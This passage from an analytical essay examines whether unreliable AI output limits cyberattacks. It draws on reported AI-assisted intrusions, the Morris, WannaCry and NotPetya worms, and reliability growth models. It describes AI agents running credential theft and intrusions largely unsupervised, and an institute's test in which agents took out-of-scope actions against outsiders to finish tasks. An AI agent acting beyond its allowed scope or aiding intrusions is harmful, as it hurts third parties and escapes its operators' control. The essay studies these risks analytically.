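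Anthropic estimates that humans did 10–20% of the total work. If that share stayed fixed, AI would let the same people do five to ten times as much as they could alone, and adding more agents would not raise the total further. Attacks could therefore increase greatly even if the reliability limit is real. People also chose the targets and set up the campaign, so checking was only part of the human work.

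There are good reasons to be sceptical of these percentages. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic measured them or what it counted as tactical work. Anthropic could see only the hackers' use of Claude, so it may have missed work that people did elsewhere. The hackers relied mostly on standard security software, and it isn't clear how much of the work credited to Claude this software did. The report also names no victims and contains no technical evidence that would help other investigators look for the same hackers.

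Anthropic sells Claude, and its report recommends that defenders use AI. This gives the company more reason to exaggerate Claude's abilities than to invent failures, so the false successes may be the most credible part of the account. However, they also make the danger look smaller.

### Attacks with fewer people

A case from the second quarter of 2026 involved much less supervision. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker, probably motivated by money, who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used a group of AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials. The agents dealt with technical problems without an operator. SiliconANGLE reports that the thefts took less than six hours. CyberInsider instead says the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours, which leaves it unclear how long the thefts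 took.

Neither account mentions false results, though there were probably some among the thousands of credentials. They may not have mattered, because a thief can quickly test a stolen password and ignore it if it fails, while a spy who plans the next stage of an operation around a false discovery has more to lose. On another attacker's server, Google found a dashboard that could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen passwords and other secrets. This software could do some of the checking that people did in the 2025 campaign, which weakens the argument's fourth premise for this kind of theft.

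In the September report that described both cases, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets, but in November it said it had. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' system found flaws, wrote attacks and carried them out with nobody involved at any stage of the intrusion. Data on one of the hackers' servers pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google identified the hackers as Russian-speaking from comments in their code but did not name a group or a state.

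People built this system and set it up, and presumably somebody wanted the stolen data, but nobody checked its work during the attack. An attacker can look at the results afterwards and ignore every target that yielded nothing, like the criminal in the earlier example. Otto doesn't give the number of attempts or successes, so the case is evidence that an attack can run unattended, but not that it does so reliably.

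Running unattended does seem to make attacks easier to notice. Otto describes the tools as giving up stealth for speed and leaving noisy traces. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) similarly describes several campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinct traces. The campaigns were tracked by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

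Such traces would help the defender in the earlier model of repeated attempts. But a warning helps little if the theft ends within six hours and nobody reads the warning until the next morning. The evidence is also one-sided, because investigators can describe only the agents whose traces they found.

### Four successes in five attacks

Switzerland has published figures that come closer to a success rate. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that attackers using AI agents broke into computer systems in four of the country's first five confirmed cases. Three of the five attacks were on operators of critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland includes electricity, water and telecommunications suppliers. Two of those three succeeded, without causing major disruption.

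These five attacks are not a random sample, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Even if they were, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from 38% to 96%. Two days before giving the figure of four in five, the Swiss agency said the agents had succeeded in every case it knew of. It did not explain the change, but a single new report of a failed attack would be enough to produce it.

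The size of this bias can be estimated with a little algebra. Let p be the true success rate, a the chance that a success is reported and b the chance that a failure is. The share of reported attacks that succeeded is then:

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If this share is 80%, the true success rate depends on how much more likely a success is to be reported:

| Successes are reported | True success rate |
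|---|---|
| as often as failures | 80% |
| 10 times as often | 29% |
| 100 times as often | 4% |
| 1,000 times as often | 0.4% |

A ratio of 100 or more is plausible. Organisations connected to the internet face failed attacks all the time, and few would report one to a government agency. Some successful attacks also go unnoticed by the victim, which pushes the estimate the other way. The four-in-five figure is therefore compatible with agents that nearly always fail.

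But a low success rate may not matter to the attacker. The Swiss agency says these agents often look for known weaknesses that nobody has fixed and can run many attacks in parallel. In the same week, Italy's national incident response team reported that it had itself observed cases where agents broke into many systems within a few hours, though it didn't say how many attempts had failed.

### The PHP flaws

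In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, led to something close to a natural experiment. A skilled team had used AI to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, and then thousands of other people tried to do the same in public.

Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) explains that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because they didn't seem exploitable. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security company Calif discovered two serious flaws in August 2026 through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted cybersecurity models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol and had working exploits in two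 weeks. Fixing the flaws then took about two months.

PHP's developers published the fixes on 21 October. Publishing a fix reveals where the flaw was, and one of the developers had predicted exploits within 15 minutes. About ten hours after the news broke, Taylor (2026) wrote in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that thousands of supposed exploits were already online but did not work against an ordinary PHP server.

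Some of the exploits had appeared to work for the people testing them, but Taylor found that they relied on a serious weakness the AI models had added to the test servers. The exploits would have failed almost anywhere else. This false success occurred outside a laboratory, and an automatic test did not catch it because the model had set up both the test and the exploit.

Many of the exploits needed the same unusual weakness, even though different people had published them. Taylor attributes this to these people letting the same few models make their decisions. That fits the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found in exam answers and Ron and colleagues found in programs. If Taylor is right, the thousands of exploits amounted to far fewer independent attempts, and we can infer little from their number about how likely it was that one of them would work.

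Taylor can't have tested thousands of programs in ten hours, but others reached similar conclusions. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quotes Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck calling many of the published exploits "garbage and nonfunctional". Google later counted hundreds of supposed exploits that had appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably written by AI.

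People used them anyway. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, and that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A day later, dozens of experts told Greig the same. There were many potential targets. One count found more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and only about one million on a fixed one, although it may have missed fixes that large hosting companies had applied early.

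### An open test with a prize

In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, the security researcher James Pavur (2026) describes putting the key to a wallet holding $500 of bitcoin on a cheap rented server running PHP and inviting people on a popular technology forum to steal it. Serious attempts came from about 20,000 internet addresses during the ten hours for which he had good records, and he estimates that tens of thousands of people took part in all. Two of them managed to start the program that could reveal the key, and only one was able to read its output.

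The winner had built an exploit specifically for the way Pavur's server was set up. Pavur concluded that the flaws were exploitable outside a laboratory, but relatively unskilled people with AI could not yet exploit such flaws. The prize was only $500, so some of these people may have given up quickly, and skilled attackers had little reason to reveal a working exploit.

Fewer than one participant in 10,000 succeeded, but one success was enough for the owner to lose the wallet's contents. If 20,000 people each had an independent one-in-20,000 chance of succeeding, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would.

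The attempts were also very visible. Over about 26 hours, Pavur's server recorded some 2,075 crashes of a type rare on a healthy PHP server. Even a few dozen in a day would give a company good reason to investigate.

### The attacks that worked

At least one group was already breaking in while experts were saying that no attempt had succeeded. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign, discovered by the security company Dream, in which attackers compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attackers had a private exploit made for one type of firewall, and Dream found signs that they had used AI tools. The public learned of the campaign on 29 October.

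The attackers narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 and broke into 24 of them, a success rate of 10% if they attacked all 240. On 22 of the 24, they only left themselves a way back in. They concentrated on the two most valuable, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. One of those two crashed, perhaps because of a fault in the attackers' own exploit, and never came back online.

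Dream doesn't say whether AI wrote the exploit or who tested it, but it describes careful preparation, which suggests that skilled people were involved. Everyone known to have had a working exploit in October, including Calif, VulnCheck and Pavur's winner, seems to have had similar expertise. A shortage of people who could tell a working exploit from a broken one would explain this pattern, and the argument's third, fourth and fifth premises predict such a shortage.

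The episode has several flaws as an experiment, though. Calif had specialist knowledge, weeks of time and access to restricted models, while most of the people who failed had only hours or days and ordinary models, some of which may have refused to help. Any of these differences could explain why Calif succeeded. Some people may also have knowingly published broken exploits to get attention. The altered test servers are better evidence than the overall failure rate, because those false results are known to have misled the people who relied on them.

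The episode also suggests roughly how long the limit lasts when an attack is hard. Dream's attackers were succeeding two days after the fixes came out, though they may have had a head start, since Amazon had recorded attempts as early as 17 October. Even so, many organisations take much longer than a few days to install a fix.

The mass attacks that many people expected had not happened by the end of October. The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes another 35 on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. Whittaker, who says he expected a wave of break-ins, attributes their absence to how hard the flaws were to exploit and to companies preparing the fixes in secret.

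No later count of victims seems to be public. The true number for October is probably higher than the published one, because confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, describes this delay in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported on 23 November that a related flaw had reopened the same route of attack.

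### Who does the counting

The Swiss and PHP figures have opposite biases. Switzerland's count came from victims, who mostly report successful attacks, while Cloudflare's came from automatic systems that record every attempt but can't always detect whether it worked. Calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts and the number of successes for the same set of attacks, and none of these reports provides both.

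Even experts with access to the records sometimes mistook an attempt for a success. The security company Sophos reported that attackers had exploited the PHP flaws, then withdrew the claim and said it had seen only a small number of failed attempts. Unit 42 said that attackers had used the same flaws to break into a European government agency. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that Unit 42 retracted this claim. The attack had happened, and the agency had been running a vulnerable PHP application, but Unit 42 could not confirm that the attackers had got in through those flaws.

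Attribution is uncertain too, and so is AI's role. Dream linked its case to China because of the language, software and AI models the attackers used, all of which anyone could use. In Switzerland, nobody has publicly identified the attackers. Investigators usually see what an attacker did to a network but not the conversation between the attacker and the agent, so they must infer how closely a person supervised the agent. Google had unusually good evidence in its November case because it had the hackers' own code, and Anthropic could read what its users had asked Claude to do.

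Most of these reports come from companies that sell AI, security products or both, and frightening attacks help their sales. But these companies don't always exaggerate. Google said in September that it had seen no fully autonomous attack, and several security companies played down the PHP flaws while the press was still reporting an emergency. The statements from the Swiss, Italian and British agencies are useful partly because they have nothing to sell, although they have their own reasons to encourage caution.

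Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The Hacker News' article on Switzerland says the attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and badly configured systems, but were faster, more persistent and cheaper than before. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the British agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

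That assessment helps explain why the PHP exploits mostly failed while agents in Switzerland and Italy broke into one system after another. If a system has no password, an agent needs few correct steps to get in, and it can move on to another system if it makes a mistake. The PHP flaws required a precise exploit for each type of server, and most people could not tell whether their exploit worked. Unreliable output seems to have hindered mainly the difficult attacks. It gave much less protection to organisations with basic weaknesses, and there are evidently many of them.

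## Can unpredictable behaviour make an attack more harmful?

The argument's fourth premise depends on wrong results harming the attacker who acts on them. But a mistake can also hurt other people, and an attacker who doesn't mind that has less reason to check results. Unreliable output might not limit such an attacker at all, and it could make the attack worse for its victims.

Some evidence comes from three famous attacks that predate language models, all of which used ordinary programs that spread from computer to computer on their own. The unexpected effects came from how these programs behaved on other people's networks, not from output that varied between runs. The three cases show that errors can make an attack more harmful, but not how often this happens, because they are famous for the damage they did, while faulty programs that never spread get little attention.

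### The Morris worm

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself across a network. According to the Second Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in his case, *United States v. Morris* (1991), Morris wanted to show how weak computer security was. He meant the worm to spread widely without drawing attention or interfering with normal work.

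The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. If so, it usually left the machine alone, but one time in seven it added another copy. Morris underestimated how often the worm would reach the same machine. A computer reached seven times would gain one extra copy on average, and one reached 700 times would gain 100. Shutting a computer down removed the copies, but people typically did that only once every week or two. Many machines crashed or stopped responding. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but they arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network.

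Nobody made an official count of the damage. The US Congress's audit office traced the press's figure of 6,000 infected computers to an estimate that the worm had reached 10% of the machines at one university (GAO, 1989). A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network estimated that it had infected 1,000 to 3,000 computers and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it within two days.

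The copying error made the worm far more disruptive, but it also ruined Morris's plan to go unnoticed. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have stayed hidden for weeks while changing people's data. The error also helped expose him. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) describes how another friend called *The New York Times* to explain that the worm was a harmless experiment gone wrong, and accidentally gave away Morris's initials.

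Morris's lack of intent to cause damage didn't help him in court, because the judges held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris had taken precautions to keep control of the worm, but the risk of losing control didn't stop him because he had underestimated it.

### WannaCry

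The WannaCry attack of May 2017 encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries and demanded a ransom. In the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, blamed North Korea and described two flaws that had limited the attack. Paying the ransom did not unlock the files, and victims stopped paying once word spread. The software also contained a kill switch, which a programmer found and used to turn it off. Bossert said the United States had been partly lucky and would not be so lucky next time.

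The first flaw limited the attackers' income but not the harm. A victim has reason to pay a ransom only if the value of the files multiplied by the chance of getting them back exceeds the ransom. If the files are worth $1,000 and the ransom is $300, that chance has to be above 30%. If the chance is zero, a well-informed victim pays nothing but still loses the files. Bossert did not know how much money WannaCry had raised but thought it was little. The Next Web's *US blames North Korea for global WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) puts the victims' losses at about $4 billion.

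The most detailed estimate covers only England's health service. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) reports that the attack disrupted a third of hospital trusts and led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. It estimates the cost at £92 million, of which £19 million was lost care and £73 million was IT work. Nobody had collected the costs systematically, so the department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of care for a week. Almost all the IT spending came after that week, when the attack was no longer spreading.

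WannaCry is usually remembered as a botched crime, but Bossert argued that its real aim was havoc, because competent extortionists would have unlocked the files of people who paid. If he was right, the broken payment system did little to hinder the attackers, but if they wanted money, it was an error that nobody corrected and that took away most of their income. The kill switch weakened the attack either way.

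### NotPetya

A month later, the NotPetya attack hit Ukraine. It looked like another extortion attempt, but Britain's Foreign Office judged that the Russian military was responsible and that the main purpose was to disrupt Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that Russian companies were among the victims. The Foreign Office attributed the wider damage to the attack's "indiscriminate design".

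The security company ESET estimated that 80% of infections were in Ukraine, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017’s biggest cybersecurity incidents*. The rest put computers out of action in about 60 countries, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and Security Affairs reports that the company expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars.

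The Moscow Times' *Britain Formally Accuses Russia of Large Scale 2017 Cyberattack* (2018) puts the total cost of NotPetya at $900 million. But Kawamoto's *UK Accuses Russia of Launching NotPetya Attacks* (2018) quotes the White House as calling it the "most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". If WannaCry cost $4 billion, either the White House was wrong or $900 million is much too low.

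Of the three cases, NotPetya best supports the claim that unpredictability doesn't restrain a reckless attacker. Outsiders can't tell whether the attackers failed to foresee the spread, the same kind of mistake Morris made, or foresaw it and accepted the damage. Either way, the risk of hitting foreign companies, including Russian ones such as the oil producer Rosneft, did not stop the attack.

### Why some attackers want control

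Other attackers do have strong reasons to avoid surprises. Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, argues that states conducting cyber operations face a trade-off between three things:

- speed, the time from starting an operation to its taking effect;
- intensity, which combines how badly it affects each target with how many targets it affects;
- control over the target's systems and over the effects.

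An improvement in one tends to make the other two worse. Maschmeyer argues that this is because these operations secretly use an opponent's own systems, and doing so unnoticed takes time and care. Secrecy is also much of their appeal, since it lowers the risk of escalation and limits damage to a state's reputation. In an article for Lawfare, he adds that a victim who discovers an operation can often end it fairly easily, for example by removing the software or cancelling the stolen login details. One conspicuous mistake can therefore waste months of preparation. In the 2026 firewall attack, for example, the attackers lost one of the two machines they cared about most because of the crash.

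The United States appears to accept slower cyber operations in exchange for control. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the military's Cyber Command puts control and intensity ahead of speed, so operations that could help within hours take weeks or months. The article attributes the delay to habits inherited from an intelligence agency, not to the technology, and recommends giving more authority to lower levels of the organisation. If that is right, restraint is partly a policy, and a government could drop it in a crisis.

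Healey (2022) objected that Maschmeyer's conclusion, that cyber operations are of limited use, ignores several important factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. Even if Maschmeyer is right about their usefulness, states may not hold back. WannaCry and NotPetya fit his trade-off well, since both had wide effects and were poorly controlled, but their creators launched them anyway.

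The threat of exposure also seems to deter attackers less in practice than in theory. The United States took seven months to blame North Korea publicly for WannaCry, and Britain took nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya. When a reporter asked what consequences North Korea would face, Bossert replied that Trump had already used almost every available means of pressure. A government under heavy sanctions has less to lose from being identified. The risk of harming its own side is a more dependable deterrent, because that harm happens whether or not anyone can prove who was responsible. Bossert said that WannaCry hit China and Russia badly, and that the victims' defences, rather than the attackers' intentions, determined who was hit.

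### Do AI agents add a new kind of surprise?

The older programs did what their authors had written, but too often or in the wrong places. An AI agent can also choose a kind of action that nobody asked for. In the July 2026 test where AISI saw agents act against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, it counted 19 such actions in total:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
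| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI concluded that the agents took these actions to complete the task, so they were not errors in the usual sense. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", suggesting a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended. An agent that is better at reaching its goal won't necessarily be better at staying within the limits its operator intended, so a rising success rate doesn't show that this problem is going away.

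Even a fairly low rate of out-of-scope actions would be awkward for an attacker who wanted to stay hidden. If each run had an 8% chance of including such an action, and the runs were independent, a campaign of 30 runs would have a 92% chance of including at least one.

The rate in real campaigns could be much higher or lower. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, and some runs influenced later ones, so the ten runs are not independent evidence. For the same reason, the table is weak evidence about which model is safer. The test conditions were also unusual, because AISI had allowed internet access, turned off the developers' safeguards and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks encourage this behaviour,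 though it also occurred in runs where the agent had everything it needed. An attacker who sends agents against targets that are too hard for them might therefore see more of it.

The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. The incident is evidence that operators can lose control of an agent, but not yet that this makes attacks more damaging. It also shows that an operator may take days to notice. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff detected it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. They contained it within about an hour. A criminal who leaves agents unattended might not find out about a similar incident until it is reported in the news.

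### Which attackers hold back?

Loss of control deters attackers only if they expect to pay for it themselves. Suppose a run succeeds with probability p and a success is worth G to the attacker. With probability q, the run also has an unintended effect that costs the attacker C. Ignoring other expenses, the run is worthwhile if:

pG > qC

The victims' losses don't appear in this expression. If p is 30% and q is 8%, the run is worthwhile for the attacker as long as their loss from an unintended effect is less than 3.75 times their gain from a success.

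A thief collecting passwords can easily meet that condition if the worst likely outcome is a closed account. An intelligence service may not, because a single incident could expose years of work or start a diplomatic crisis. Extortionists fall between the two. They may not care about accidental victims, but they need people to believe that paying works, and a very large accident attracts police and governments. A state that wants disruption may even welcome accidental spread until it reaches the state's own companies or allies.

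This assumes that attackers know q, but even a capable person can misjudge it badly, as Morris did. AI agents may be even harder to judge. AISI tests them regularly, yet it wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity. Some cautious attackers will therefore launch attacks that they would have called off had they known q.

Unreliable agents mainly deter attackers who fear the consequences of a mistake, and those attackers are also the most likely to limit the damage. Unreliability could therefore reduce the number of attacks but leave the remaining ones more reckless on average.

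## What can reliability growth models predict?

Attackers who fear mistakes have the most to gain if agents become dependable. Engineers have forecast this kind of improvement in other systems since the 1960s using reliability growth models, which are equations that predict how a system's failure rate falls as people find and fix its faults.

Reliability growth models are based on a process the US military calls "test, analyze, and fix". Engineers run a system until it fails, work out why, change the design and test it again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes three uses for the models: planning how much testing a system needs, estimating how reliable it is now, and projecting how reliable it will become.

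### Three models

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the earliest models for software in 1972. Suppose a program starts with N faults, and each fault that remains causes failures at the same rate φ. Programmers remove one fault after every failure. While they wait for failure number i, the program's failure rate is:

rᵢ = φ(N − (i − 1))

As *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) explains, programmers don't know N or φ, so they choose the values that make the observed failure times most probable. If N is 14 and φ is 1.25% per run, the failure rate starts at 17.5% and falls by 1.25 percentage points with each repair. It reaches 5% after ten repairs and zero after fourteen.

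Goel and Okumoto's model of 1979 gives the expected number of failures m by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the number of failures expected if testing continued forever, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes failures. The failure rate at time t is abe^(−bt). According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), this model differs from the Jelinski-Moranda model mainly because the total number of failures is random and only its average is fixed. If a is 14, b is 0.0125 and t counts runs, the model predicts ten failures by run 100, when the failure rate is 5%. The rate then halves every 55 runs.

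The third model began with an observation. In 1964, Duane plotted failures of aircraft accessories against testing time, with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points tended to fall on a straight line. Crow turned this into a statistical model in 1974:

N(t) = λt^β

N(t) now means the expected number of failures by time t, and λ sets the scale. Failures become rarer if the exponent β is below 1, which means the system is improving, and more frequent if β is above 1. The failure rate at time t is λβt^(β−1).

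With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the expected number of failures is the square root of the number of runs, which gives 10 failures by run 100 and 20 by run 400. The failure rate halves between those runs, from 5% to 2.5%. Each further halving requires four times as many total runs, so the rate reaches 1% at run 2,500 and 0.1% only at run 250,000.

These values are fairly ordinary. *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for 1 − β in industrial testing. At those values, halving the failure rate takes about three to ten times as many runs.

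Software shows the same pattern. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give test results for a military-style command and control program. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They attribute this to differences in how often faults cause failures. The frequent ones appear early and get fixed first, and the remaining faults take longer to find and matter less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

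That counts against the Jelinski-Moranda model, which treats all faults as equally likely to cause a failure. *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* accepts that conclusions from the model have limited applicability, but defends it as a simple way to get a basic idea of a program's reliability.

### Why forecasts disagree

Models can agree about the past and disagree badly about the future. The examples above all have about ten failures by run 100 and a failure rate of 5% at that point. By run 400, they have moved far apart:

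| Model | Failures by run 100 | Failure rate | Failures by run 400 | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 10 | 5% | 14 | 0.12% |
| Power law | 10 | 5% | 20 | 2.5% |

The two forecasts for run 400 differ by a factor of about 20, but the first 100 runs would barely help anyone choose between them. For example, the Goel-Okumoto model predicts 6.5 failures in the first 50 runs and the power law predicts 7.1.

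Littlewood and Strigini agree that nobody can pick the right model in advance. They recommend applying several models to the same system and checking which ones predict its next failures well. They think this often makes accurate forecasts possible for modest levels of reliability, if future use resembles past use.

Extending a fitted curve beyond its data can also reverse the trend it shows. In *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, Huynh (2026) fitted a curve to 14 days of failures in an IBM program, during which failures came faster and faster. When extended to 21 days, the curve shows failures becoming rarer after about day 14.6. A forecaster would want to know this turning point, but it lies just beyond the data, so it comes from the choice of equation. Huynh also used simulated records to test one method of inferring such turning points. In 200 records of a difficult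 kind, the method gave a single definite answer only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

### Do AI agents fit the assumptions?

In their basic forms, these models assume that engineers repair a single system, the conditions of use stay the same, somebody notices every failure, and repairs add no new faults. AI agents that attack computer networks fit none of these assumptions well.

Most people who run an agent cannot repair the language model inside it. NIST's *NHPP power law* says that once improvements stop, the failure rate stays at its last level. Running an unchanged agent another thousand times therefore doesn't make it more reliable, even if the growth curve predicts that it will.

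A new model replaces the old system rather than repairing it, so a repair curve fitted to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would not have predicted GPT-6 Astra's success there. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that evidence about an AI system goes out of date when its model or tools change. They suggest treating each update as a repair and recording the version alongside each failure. This could work if several versions were tested on the same tasks, but the forecast would then depend on a trend across models, as time-horizon forecasts do.

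Nondeterminism makes even a single repair hard to check. The National Research Council observes that ordinary code responds the same way each time it is given the same task. A programmer can therefore confirm that a repair fixed a failed case by rerunning that case once. But an agent that fails a task in 10% of its runs would still pass a single rerun 90% of the time after a useless repair. It would have to pass 29 times in a row before its developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 10%.

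A system's reliability depends on the setting in which it is used. The National Research Council gives the example of a machine that engineers test and repair in the cold and then test in the heat. It may fail more often in the second test even though it has fewer faults. Littlewood and Strigini say that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one setting to another. Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) criticizes papers on growth models for rarely discussing whether the tests resemble what customers do.

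Attackers face defenders who try to change the conditions an attack depends on, often in response to successful attacks. Weather and customers also change, but usually not in response to a system's successes. Suppose an agent's failure rate has fallen to 2.5% after 400 runs, as in the power-law example, and defenders then make a change that stops one run in ten. The failure rate rises to about 12%, roughly where it was at run 17.

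False success undermines the assumption that somebody notices every failure. An agent might fail in 5% of its runs and never improve. If it reports all its failures at first but later reports half of them as successes, the recorded failure rate falls from 5% to 2.5%, the same drop as in the power-law example. Nobody repairs the hidden faults, because nobody knows about them.

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) warns of a similar problem in long tasks, where small errors can build up for hours or days without affecting the reported completion rate. Sometimes it is also unclear what counts as a failure. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that ordinary software has a specification that defines failure, whereas judging a language model's answer can be subjective, and automatic scoring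 can be inconsistent. Failure is easier to judge when an attack has a clear goal, such as reaching a particular file.

The assumption that repairs add no faults is called perfect debugging, and it is doubtful even for ordinary programs. Littlewood and Strigini write that a model can easily allow for repairs that do nothing, but not for repairs that introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad repair can do. Retraining a language model changes numbers that the model also uses for other tasks, so improving one ability can damage another. Pan and colleagues list this among the risks of AI systems that update themselves.

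These problems can bias a forecast in different directions. A growth model could easily underestimate future agents, because a new release may be much better than its predecessor. Hidden failures and changes by defenders are more likely to make the model overestimate the agent.

### Has anyone applied the models to AI?

There is very little work on language models, but there is some on other kinds of AI. The clearest example is Pan and colleagues' study of self-driving cars tested in California from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted 479 occasions on which a car left autonomous mode and calculated the rate per distance driven. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Zoox's stayed flat. Waymo's appeared to fall slightly, but the fall was indistinguishable from chance after accounting for how irregularly the events occurred.

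The distances were essential because the number of failures alone doesn't show how often a system fails. Pan and colleagues say that the same methods would work for AI agents if someone recorded each failure together with the agent's version and how much work it had done. No public collection of such records from real use seems to exist. Reports of individual incidents can't fill the gap because, like reports of cyberattacks, they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

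Pan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Faddi and colleagues, who fitted growth models to an image classifier's mistakes as they retrained it to resist deliberately altered pictures. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses the power law to estimate how many test miles self-driving cars need. *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) discusses growth models as background to forecasting outages of machine-learning services. Those outages are more like the server errors that ended many of Claude's runs in Erdem's test than like Claude's own mistakes.

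Two papers connect the equations to AI agents. *DarwinNet* (2026) uses the power law to describe how a computer network might mature as AI agents rewrite its communication rules. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) models an agent's run as a series of moves between states, such as planning or using a tool, until it succeeds or fails. If success at any one step is unlikely, and failure is much less likely still, the chance that the agent has succeeded by a given step follows the Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 1.

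*Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies Goel and Okumoto's equation to a different process. Their curve levels off because programmers are running out of faults to fix. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the agent never changes, and the curve levels off because the agent has probably finished the task. The result therefore can't predict how much better the next agent will be. The tests also used simulated runs, so they don't show how well the method describes real agents.

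### How many successes prove reliability?

The alternative to forecasting is to test the finished system. If an agent fails with probability p in each run, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%, so the number of runs has to satisfy:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

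| To show a failure rate below | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below p takes roughly 3/p runs without a failure. For a 1% limit, that is 299 runs, or 473 if one of them fails. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure.

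GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes on Zero Energy fall far short of 299. At the median cost of $168 a run, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. The result would apply only to that network, and testing would have to start over for a new model.

Testing aircraft software long enough to confirm that it meets its reliability target is impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

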